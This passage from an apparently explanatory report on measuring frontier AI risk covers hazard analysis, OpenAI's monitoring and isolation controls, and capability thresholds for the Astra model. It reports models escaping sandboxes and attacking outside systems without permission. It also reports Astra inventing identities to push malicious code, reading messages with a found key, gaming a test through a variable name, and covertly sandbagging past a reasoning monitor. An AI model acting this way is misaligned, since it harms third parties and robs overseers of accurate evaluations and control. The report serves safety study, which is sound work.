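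Khlaaf argues that neither method suits AI, because both come from hardware, where parts wear out or break at random. An engineer can measure how often a certain pump fails and expect similar pumps to fail as often. Software fails because of its design, and it will fail again in the same conditions until somebody changes the design. A forgotten network route has no comparable failure rate. It might go unused for a year, and then every agent that looks for it could escape through it. A fault tree without probabilities can still show which controls would all have to fail before an agent got out.

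Some decisions need probabilities. In *probabilistic risk assessment*, engineers estimate the likelihood and severity of sequences of events, such as the failures that would lead to damage in a nuclear reactor's core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) modifies the method for AI systems, which have little history of failure to calculate from. Assessors choose broad probability bands, for example an order of magnitude wide, rather than exact values, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card for the system.

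The bands widen quickly when assessors multiply them. If a harm requires three steps, and each has a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the probability of all three lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. That range is precise enough for a company that accepts any probability below 1 in 100, but not for choosing between two designs with nearly the same band.

Assessors also need a way to find hazards that nobody has listed. The taxonomy for this method, PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, has four top-level categories: what the system can do, what specialised knowledge it has, how it can interact with its surroundings, and where harm could occur. Assessors reason forward from the system to possible harms and backward from harms to possible causes. For example, they might ask who could suffer if an agent has access to a network, then ask how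 a hospital could have lost its records. The taxonomy has five levels, from these categories down to individual hazards, but the published version shows only the top three, with examples promised for the other two, so assessors have to supply the specific hazards themselves.

Pathway modelling is similar to this approach but simpler. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses flowcharts to trace the steps from hazard to harm for six risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The flowcharts emphasise the order of the steps more than their probabilities, so that readers can see where a safeguard would interrupt the sequence. Flowcharts work less well when many parts affect one another and small disturbances build up. For those cases, the paper suggests methods such as STPA.

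Ziosi and colleagues say that established hazard analysis methods are still used comparatively little on the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument for an AI agent that works inside a company, and found causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. In an earlier trial, Rismani and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models. They found social and ethical hazards as well as technical ones, many of them in the interactions between models, users and development teams.

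These results are encouraging but modest. Both trials produced lists of hazards, and neither followed a system to see whether acting on the list prevented accidents. A longer list isn't always better, because engineers have limited time and some of the hazards may be trivial. A good trial of probabilistic risk assessment would have two separate teams assess the same AI system. If one team put a risk at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in a million, the number on the report card would depend more on the team than on the system.

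### What a control makes measurable

A hazard analysis produces requirements, and measurement begins once somebody builds a control to meet them. In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced new requirements for its research, including isolation and monitoring, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Programs that run code written by a model now need stronger isolation from the rest of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI also says it designed its network controls so that one compromised program or service can't, by itself, give access to the internet or to other internal networks. This is the kind of constraint that STPA produces, and an inspector can test it by assuming that each component in turn has been compromised and checking whether that opens a route to the internet or another internal network. Testing 40 components takes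 40 checks, and testing every pair would take another 780, which is one reason to automate the work. OpenAI says it is investing in using its own models to test these boundaries continuously against simulated attacks.

The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text) it produces. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

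A monitor like this has at least five measurable properties: coverage, missed detections, false alarms, the time people take to respond, and cost.

**Coverage** is the share of relevant activity that a control applies to. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier monitoring did not cover every training run or other use of models with tools. The August rules require monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. They require monitoring for every use with tools of Astra, a newer model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking ability.

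Outsiders have measured part of this coverage. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe a three-week exercise in which they had access to OpenAI's code and internal documents. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of one class of internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring at the time, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. The figure for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was 99.2%.

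A monitor can miss dangerous behaviour even in traffic that is eligible for monitoring. Suppose 85% of traffic is eligible, and the monitor catches 90% of the dangerous behaviour there. It then catches 0.85 × 0.9 = 76.5% of all dangerous behaviour, if such behaviour is equally common in eligible and ineligible traffic. Of the 23.5% that gets past, 15 percentage points come from missing coverage, so the company would gain more by extending the monitor to the remaining traffic than by eliminating its misses in the traffic already covered.

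**Missed detections** are much harder to count because they trigger no alert. If 100 of a million agent sessions involve serious misconduct and the monitor catches 90, an auditor reading unflagged sessions at random would have to read about 300,000 for a 95% chance of finding one of the 10 it missed. This helps explain why OpenAI said, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, that it could not yet confidently measure the rate of missed detections on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests.

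The practical alternative is to stage misconduct and measure how much of it the monitor catches. If the monitor catches 45 of 50 staged cases, its detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. This result applies only to the kinds of misconduct the testers thought of. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the monitor. Using several sources is sensible because recorded incidents are realistic but include only what somebody has already noticed.

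**False alarms** limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If the monitor in the example wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions, it raises about 10,000 false alarms along with its 90 correct ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. Staff will soon stop taking the alarms seriously. A second stage that dismisses 99% of the false alarms, but also 5% of the genuine ones, would leave them with about 100 false alarms and 86 genuine ones. People can handle that number, which makes OpenAI's staged design attractive, but the whole monitor would then catch about 86% of the misconduct instead of 90%.

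A company that reports only a monitor's miss rate, or only its false-alarm rate, has shown very little about how well the monitor works, because a monitor could get a perfect miss rate by flagging every session or a perfect false-alarm rate by flagging none.

**Time to respond** depends heavily on when timing starts. OpenAI's first 30 minutes begin when the monitoring system flags a concern, which may be some time after the agent starts to misbehave. The teams then have up to another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could continue for an hour after the flag even if everyone meets their targets. That would be too slow for the agent in the STPA example, which needed only 40 minutes to reach a valuable machine.

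Real responses can be slower than the targets. In September, an agent in training gained limited access to the internet. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that the monitor detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. If the August rule on critical boundaries applied to this alert, they were about two hours late.

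According to 日本時事新聞's summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If staff spent most of the September delay deciding what to do, a faster stop would have saved them little time. An average for the whole response would not show which step was slowest, so a company has to record separately when the misconduct began, when the monitor detected it, when a person looked, when somebody gave the order and when the agent stopped.

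Controls use computing power and staff time, and they can delay work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, though this varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in August many research tasks were still on hold until they could meet the new standards. These delays may well have cost the company more than the extra computing power.

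The cost of a control matters for safety because companies in a hurry may quietly reduce an expensive one. A falling coverage figure would reveal this, as long as someone keeps measuring coverage. Companies can use such figures as key control indicators only if they decide in advance what level is too low.

### When layers fail together

OpenAI relies on three kinds of safeguard: monitoring, security measures that limit what a model can reach, and *alignment*, which means training the model to behave as its developers intend. Engineers call this *defence in depth*. When one layer fails, another is meant to hold, and whether it does depends on how often the layers fail on the same cases.

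Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three controls misses 10% of dangerous cases. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that 5% of cases defeat all three controls together. Each control still misses 10% overall, but half of its misses are now shared and the other half are its own. The share that gets through is

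0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95)³ ≈ 0.050

or about 1 in 20. That is 50 times as many as before, and no test of a single control would show any difference.

If the company added a fourth control with the same weakness, about 1 case in 20 would still get through. It would do better to replace one of its three controls with a different kind, even a worse one that a buyer comparing individual scores would reject. If the replacement misses 30% of cases but its misses are independent of those of the other two, only about 1 case in 63 gets through.

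Layers tend to fail together when they share something, such as a server, training examples or a mistaken assumption. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This helps because people can't read everything that thousands of agents do, and the defence can improve along with the models. But if OpenAI trains the guarding model in much the same way as the model it guards, the two may have the same blind spots. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers after the September case.

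To measure this dependence, testers have to run all three controls on the same cases. With 200 planted cases and the numbers above, they should expect about 0.2 cases to get past all three controls if the misses are independent and about 10 if the controls share a weakness, which is an easy difference to detect. But testers will find a shared weakness only if the 200 cases include the type that exploits it, and that is the type they are least likely to know about. If no cases get past all three, the result therefore supports independence only for the kinds of case tested.

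Any one of OpenAI's layers can stop a dangerous case by itself, but a case reaches the staff through its monitor only if every stage passes it on. An extra stage therefore reduces false alarms but gives the monitor another chance to miss a genuine case. A company that announces "four checks" should say whether they are layers or stages.

### Analysing a system with no fixed use

The methods in this section were developed for machines with a known purpose. An engineer who analyses a railway signal knows what it is for, what its boundaries are and roughly how often its parts fail. Engineers don't have this knowledge about a general-purpose model, because people use it for tasks as different as writing wedding speeches and running chemical plants, and connect it to tools that its developer has never seen. Ziosi and colleagues note that what such a system can do depends on its prompts, tools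 and surroundings, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse it.

Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system can find new ways to fail. They compare the assessor's task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. If they are right, any list of hazards may be out of date by the time somebody finishes it.

Safety engineers have a good answer to the first part of this objection. Khlaaf argues that if a system has no boundary, its developers should define one, and borrows the idea of an *operational design domain* from self-driving cars. A carmaker might state that its car can drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and without snow. Engineers then analyse the hazards within those limits and how the car could end up outside them. They could do the same for a language model that summarises patients' notes in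 a particular hospital.

Limiting a hazard analysis to a defined domain works better when someone can enforce the boundary. In the isolated test environment, the company chooses the tools, the data and the length of each run, so the analysis can be quite thorough. The developer of a public chatbot might define its domain as office work and education, but people will still ask it about chest pain. If 30% of real conversations fall outside the domain, the analysis doesn't cover them. The developer can at least measure that share, and publishing the domain without it leaves out the most important figure.

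Feakins and colleagues recommend careful engineering throughout development, which doesn't require a complete list of uses. Developers could, for example, change a model's training to limit its knowledge of weapons, or consider the dangers of a new design before they build it. They need someone with the authority to change the plan, because otherwise the analysis becomes what safety engineers call "paper safety", where the company writes a document to approve what it was going to do anyway.

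OpenAI has moved some way towards this position. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. But OpenAI concedes that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new and complex behaviour.

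STPA partly avoids the problem, since its analysts start from losses and need neither a list of uses nor a failure rate. They can require that staff be able to stop an agent without predicting why staff will want to. The analysis still depends on how they draw the control loop. If they draw one agent, they won't ask what happens when several agents exchange messages. A second team that draws its own diagram might notice the omission, so disagreement between two teams is a rough but useful measure of how complete an analysis is.

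The engineers haven't answered the part of the objection about the lack of a stable failure rate. A fire door that held for an hour in last year's test will probably hold for an hour this year, because fire behaves the same way from year to year. A monitor that caught 90% of planted misconduct by one model may catch less from its successor, which might behave differently or reveal less of its reasoning. A company can reduce this problem by repeating the tests with every new model before giving it access to anything valuable.

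## Testing capabilities against thresholds set in advance

A company that repeats its safety tests for every new model also needs a rule for deciding when its existing safeguards are no longer strong enough. Developers of the most capable models use capability thresholds for this. They test for the relevant abilities with *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which check whether a model can, for example, break into a well-defended computer or help a beginner grow a virus.

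### From a threat to a score

The procedure starts with a *threat model*, an account of who could do harm with an AI system and how. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021. It must be either immediate or irreversible. There must be a plausible path from the system's ability to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure that ability. Three areas meet these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

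Next, the company states which capability would matter. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a beginner with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Testing this directly would mean asking beginners to make a weapon, so OpenAI instead uses four tests of practical laboratory skill, because it assumes beginners mainly lack that skill.

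Each test has an *indicative threshold*, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. One test has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Human experts averaged 22% on it, and OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 56% on this test and passed the indicative threshold on three of the four tests.

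The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for more thorough work, such as a laboratory study. The group considers the scores but isn't bound by them, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

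The weakness of this approach is that a high score on a stand-in test may not mean a model can help someone in practice. A model might beat most virologists at finding the mistake in a written protocol and still be of little use to a beginner who contaminates every sample. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and says that further studies in real laboratories may change this conclusion.

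### Getting the model's best performance

Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should therefore imitate a capable adversary by using the model's highest settings, the best supporting software available and a version that hardly ever refuses.

Testers also have to decide how many tries to allow. If a model solves a task with probability p in one try, its chance of solving it at least once in n independent tries is

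1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If tries are independent, a model that solves a task 30% of the time in one try will solve it at least once in ten tries 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97% of the time. The relevant figure depends on the attacker's situation. Attackers who write an *exploit* (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) on their own computer can keep trying until it works, so 97% is the better guide. If the first failed attempt would alert the defenders, the attacker's chance is closer to 30%.

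In practice, repeated attempts are rarely independent. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on Astra's results, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had the same chance of being solved and the attempts were independent, Sol would have solved about 96% within four. Evidently it solves some of the programs nearly every time and others almost never. An average of 30% could likewise come from a model that always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven, in which case extra attempts would add nothing. Testers can make this distinction clear by publishing the success rate for each task.

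Refusals also distort scores. On one of the four biology tests, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions, Astra scored 63%, below the indicative threshold of 80%. But it had declined to give full answers to many of the questions, and OpenAI counted those as correct, which added 16 correct answers and raised the score to 90%. If Astra had answered those 16 as accurately as the other 44, it would have scored about 86%, and if it had got half of them right, 77%. Astra therefore probably has the ability being tested, though this conclusion depends on an assumption about answers that nobody saw. Counting refusals as correct overstates the ability if anything, which is the safer error when deciding whether to add safeguards. Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse is better, and OpenAI did that for its tests of Critical ability in biology.

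OpenAI's framework treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability, because someone may later find better tools or prompts. Passing a sound test is therefore stronger evidence than failing one, since a pass shows that the model can do the task, while a failure may mean that the testers elicited the capability poorly.

### How OpenAI assessed Astra

OpenAI went through the whole procedure for Astra's hacking ability in August and September 2026, and for the first time concluded that one of its models had reached Critical. A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it satisfies either of two conditions:

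- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against hardened targets.

"Hardened" systems are ones that engineers have given extra protection against attack. Security researchers call a previously unknown flaw a *zero-day*.

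OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical ability. It had reached this view the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, doubt leads to more safeguards, whereas waiting for proof would have let the work go on as before.

One of the tests was ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed the problem. It earns credit for up to 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to being able to run any program, which earns full marks. Astra scored 100%, but that doesn't mean every attempt worked. The scoring combines five attempts, so a model that reached the last step only half the time would still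 score at least 97% on average.

OpenAI also suspected *contamination*, meaning that the answers had been in Astra's training data. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different flaw from the following year and used it to take control. To reduce the problem, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on these and Sol 11.5%, according to noze.

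The scores of 100% and 39% probably measure different things, so the drop between them may not show the effect of contamination. OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of full control and doesn't mention partial credit. Since 39% of 20 flaws is not a whole number, the newer score is probably an average over repeated attempts, whereas the older score combines five. The newer flaws may also be harder. The comparison between models is more reliable, and on the newer set Astra did more than three times as well as Sol. Astra also found and used two zero-days during this test, which is closer to what the first condition describes than any score for exploiting flaws someone else found.

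To test that condition properly, OpenAI's experts had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Astra could run up to 64 sub-agents and had web access, source code and standard debugging tools. The experts supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

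An outside test by the security company Irregular complicates this conclusion. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges on current software and hardware, without planting any flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved far more of them than Sol and found several zero-days, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. One of its browser attacks worked only because the test setup had switched off the content sandbox, a protective layer.

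| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known V8 flaws, combining five attempts | 78.5% | 100% |
| Newer ExploitBench set | Exploit 20 V8 flaws too recent for Astra's training data | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws into working exploits, with no partial credit | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
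| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Attack current real systems | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Both of OpenAI's conditions mention hardened targets, so Irregular's finding seems to contradict OpenAI's. OpenAI let Astra work on the browser for 41 hours with dozens of sub-agents, which may explain some of the difference. Chance could also play a part. Irregular's hardest category had only seven challenges, and a model able to solve a third of such challenges would fail all seven about 6% of the time. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". Irregular's predictions of difficulty were not very accurate, since Astra solved 39% of the challenges labelled Hard but only 30% of those labelled Medium.

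The bigger gap in OpenAI's evidence is that its experts described successful attacks on only one browser and one operating system, so the claim about "many" critical systems is an extrapolation. This extrapolation is reasonable because Astra found zero-days in several other products during Irregular's tests. Still, the Critical finding is a cautious expert judgement supported by two impressive demonstrations, and another careful assessor could have concluded only that they "cannot rule out" Critical capability.

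OpenAI put safeguards in place before the final verdict. In August it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new isolation and monitoring rules, and strengthened the encryption of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It also delayed the release and held back some large training runs for future versions. It restarted the main run on 28 August.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to vetted users. When OpenAI asked Astra for working demonstrations of exploits, it completed 2.4% of the requests under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the access programme for security professionals. The underlying ability was the same in both cases, so testing only the public version would have badly understated it.

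The framework says that if a model reaches Critical, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical standard", but it doesn't define that standard. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but its two announcements about Astra mention no update. Outsiders can therefore compare Astra's abilities with a threshold published in advance, but they have no published standard for judging its safeguards.

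### Thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists capability thresholds, but it says the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low. The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow unilaterally.

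One of its thresholds concerns automating AI research. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace is a demanding standard. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double the pace would bring two ninefold gains, which multiply to 81-fold.

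Anthropic adopted the new approach partly because crossing a threshold under the old policy could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports Anthropic's view that this gave it an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed. A written argument reduces that incentive but is harder for outsiders to check than a score. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined one such argument, from Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, which had seen some non-public material, did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, but its review leaves open how high the risk was.

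Anthropic has also reworded its threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people trying to build such weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to Anthropic's August risk report, its models may provide significant help but do not meet the new threshold, so they might well have met the old one.

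Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that a company may sometimes have good evidence for loosening a rule, but objects that companies do so too easily. The purpose of a threshold was to agree in advance on what would happen if it was crossed. Anthropic could fairly answer that its first wording was vague, since a good textbook might "significantly help" somebody. A company that rewrites a threshold could answer much of the objection by publishing its verdict on the next few models under both wordings.

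Google DeepMind sets thresholds at more than one level. Its framework defines Critical Capability Levels and uses early-warning evaluations to detect when a model is approaching one. Google DeepMind (2025) says the company also explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists risk assessment and risk mitigation as separate steps. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, which trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards when a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). Intermediate levels should weaken the incentive that worried Anthropic, because a company has less reason to deny crossing a threshold when the consequences are modest, but they also create more thresholds to argue about.

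### When tests stop working

A test is *saturated* when models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI retired two of its older hacking tests after they became saturated, and ExploitBench is now saturated too. A saturated test still shows that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not how much more capable the next model is. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted Anthropic as "less confident" in its assessment of an internal model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

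The remaining measures can disagree. By Mowshowitz's reading of the August report, a general index of ability put this internal model only about a month of progress ahead. But on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for the company's Mythos 5 model. A company could play the change down or advertise it by choosing which result to emphasise.

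METR's *time horizon* was meant to avoid saturation by using a scale with no fixed maximum. METR measures how long skilled people need for each task in a collection, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form,

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs, k sets how steeply the chance falls, and h is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 4 hours and k is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

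Although the scale has no maximum, a collection of tasks can measure only a limited range. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, reached the top of the range its tasks could measure, and the confidence interval was very wide. At that point, a few long tasks determine the result. If a collection has only four tasks longer than 16 hours, for example, a model's estimated horizon may be below 16 hours if it solves one of them and well above 16 hours if it solves three, a difference that could come from two lucky runs.

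Longer tasks would help, but calibrating them takes a lot of skilled work. To time three people on each of 50 tasks that take 40 hours, METR would need 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's time. By the time it finished, models might be too capable for the new tasks to measure as well. Time horizons can still be measured for weaker abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated one for competition mathematics that models do without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI's system card reports horizons of 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, with a warning that contamination may have inflated the second figure.

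Badly built tests can mislead in other ways. In one biology test, Astra had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. Some interim versions of the model inferred this from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true". Astra's final score was 0%. Picking one protein at random would score 20%, so the score is weak evidence of what Astra knows about biology. OpenAI has retired the test.

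A model could also hide what it can do, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions on which it underperformed. The same monitor flagged nearly all of Sol's attempts. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra. The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag on request, but it isn't evidence that Astra does so unasked. Still, if a threshold were set at 75%, this much sandbagging would move Astra's score from above it to below it.

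### What a model can do and what it tends to do

All the tests so far measure what happens when somebody asks for the dangerous behaviour. To learn how often a model misbehaves without being asked, testers have to give it a different task and an opportunity to misbehave.

After the July break-in, OpenAI took the hardest problems in ExploitGym and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby systems that the model had no permission to attack. Sol attacked these systems in 56% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of its runs. In a separate study, OpenAI told Astra to attack the planted targets and it succeeded in some runs, so lack of skill doesn't explain its restraint. Astra is the more capable hacker of the two but had the lower propensity to attack in this test.

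A model that makes no attack in 300 runs could still have a true attack rate as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. The test also covered only two planted systems and one kind of temptation. OpenAI acknowledges this limit and says it did not build training exercises to match the test.

The UK AI Security Institute got a different result when it gave Astra difficult hacking problems in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. In some cases it invented identities to persuade developers to accept malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside projects in 2 of 500 runs. A company could therefore cut this rate sharply by writing clearer instructions, but it shouldn't quote the zero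 from OpenAI's test as Astra's general rate of attack.

These results are harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high effort setting and 51% at the highest. Recognition matters less for tests of ability than for tests of behaviour, because a model can't fake a skill it lacks but can easily behave well when it thinks someone is watching. Recognition can also make a model behave worse in a test than it would elsewhere. Astra often considered that the Institute's environment might be simulated, and it may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt. That would be only partly reassuring, because the Institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment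 as simulated before they acted.

One way round the problem is to test models on real work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, and had Astra and Sol each take the next turn while another model simulated the tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one run, Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read workplace messages without asking. Astra's rate was about 0.06%, but a company that ran a million such tasks would still see around 630 flagged cases. Mentions of a possible evaluation still appeared in 9.6% of Astra's runs, compared with 0.8% of the original conversations.

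Propensity tests have already failed to warn of serious misalignment. After its models attacked outside systems, Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can't solve by permitted means. These tests should catch a repetition, but testers still have to anticipate other situations that could lead a model to misbehave before they can test for them.

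### From ability to risk

Even a perfect measurement of a model's abilities would not show who will use it, how often they will try to do harm, or what defences they will meet. For this reason, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that figure to help set capability thresholds.

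An invented example shows how the two connect. Suppose a government will accept at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an AI-assisted attack that does over $1 billion in damage. Twenty groups a year would attempt one with a certain model, and real defences would stop 99% of the attacks that succeed in a laboratory. The model's laboratory success rate would then have to stay below

0.001 ÷ (20 × 0.01) = 0.005, or 0.5%

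With 200 groups, the limit would fall to 0.05%. If there were still 20 groups but defences stopped 99.9% of attacks, it would rise to 5%. The second limit is 100 times the first, and no test of the model could show which is right.

Koessler and colleagues know that estimates like these are unreliable, so they suggest that companies continue to rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions. That seems sensible as long as the estimates are published too. Someone who knows that a threshold assumes 20 groups can object if police find 200, but they can't correct a statement that mentions only "meaningful" help, because it contains no number to check.

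In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, also from 2024, Atoosa Kasirzadeh raises the more basic objection that the measurements in company frameworks need better validity and reliability. A test is valid if it measures what the threshold describes. ExploitBench is only partly valid, because it uses known flaws and the Critical threshold concerns unknown ones. An assessment is reliable if a second competent team would reach the same verdict, which is doubtful for Astra as long as "many" and "hardened" have no agreed meaning. OpenAI could make the assessment more reliable by choosing ten systems in advance and requiring successful attacks on, say, five of them within 48 hours. It would have to change the systems regularly and keep the current list secret from the people who train the model.

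Developers can reasonably answer demands for full risk estimates by pointing out that before release there are no users to observe, and that a new kind of harm has no past cases to count. Capability is the part of the risk they can measure in time to act on it. OpenAI also considers some other parts by asking whether Astra would reduce the skill, time or money attackers need to cause particular disasters, such as a major intrusion into the financial system.

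The reply is weaker as a reason for choosing which dangers to track. Choosing the measurable ones is practical, but it doesn't make the others less likely. OpenAI includes an ability in its three main areas only if it can be measured. It places nuclear weapons in a lower category, partly because nobody can fully study their development without access to classified information. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy and weapons development, but for now the company tests only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess.

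## Learning from near misses when no serious harm has occurred

As developers point out, a new kind of harm has no past cases to count. That empty record is evidence that the danger is small, as some people argue, but it is much weaker evidence than it looks.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose each run of an AI system has the same small probability p of causing a catastrophe, and the runs are independent. The chance of getting through n runs without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record counts against any value of p that would have made such a record very unlikely, and statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The highest value of p that is still compatible with the record is the one for which

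(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

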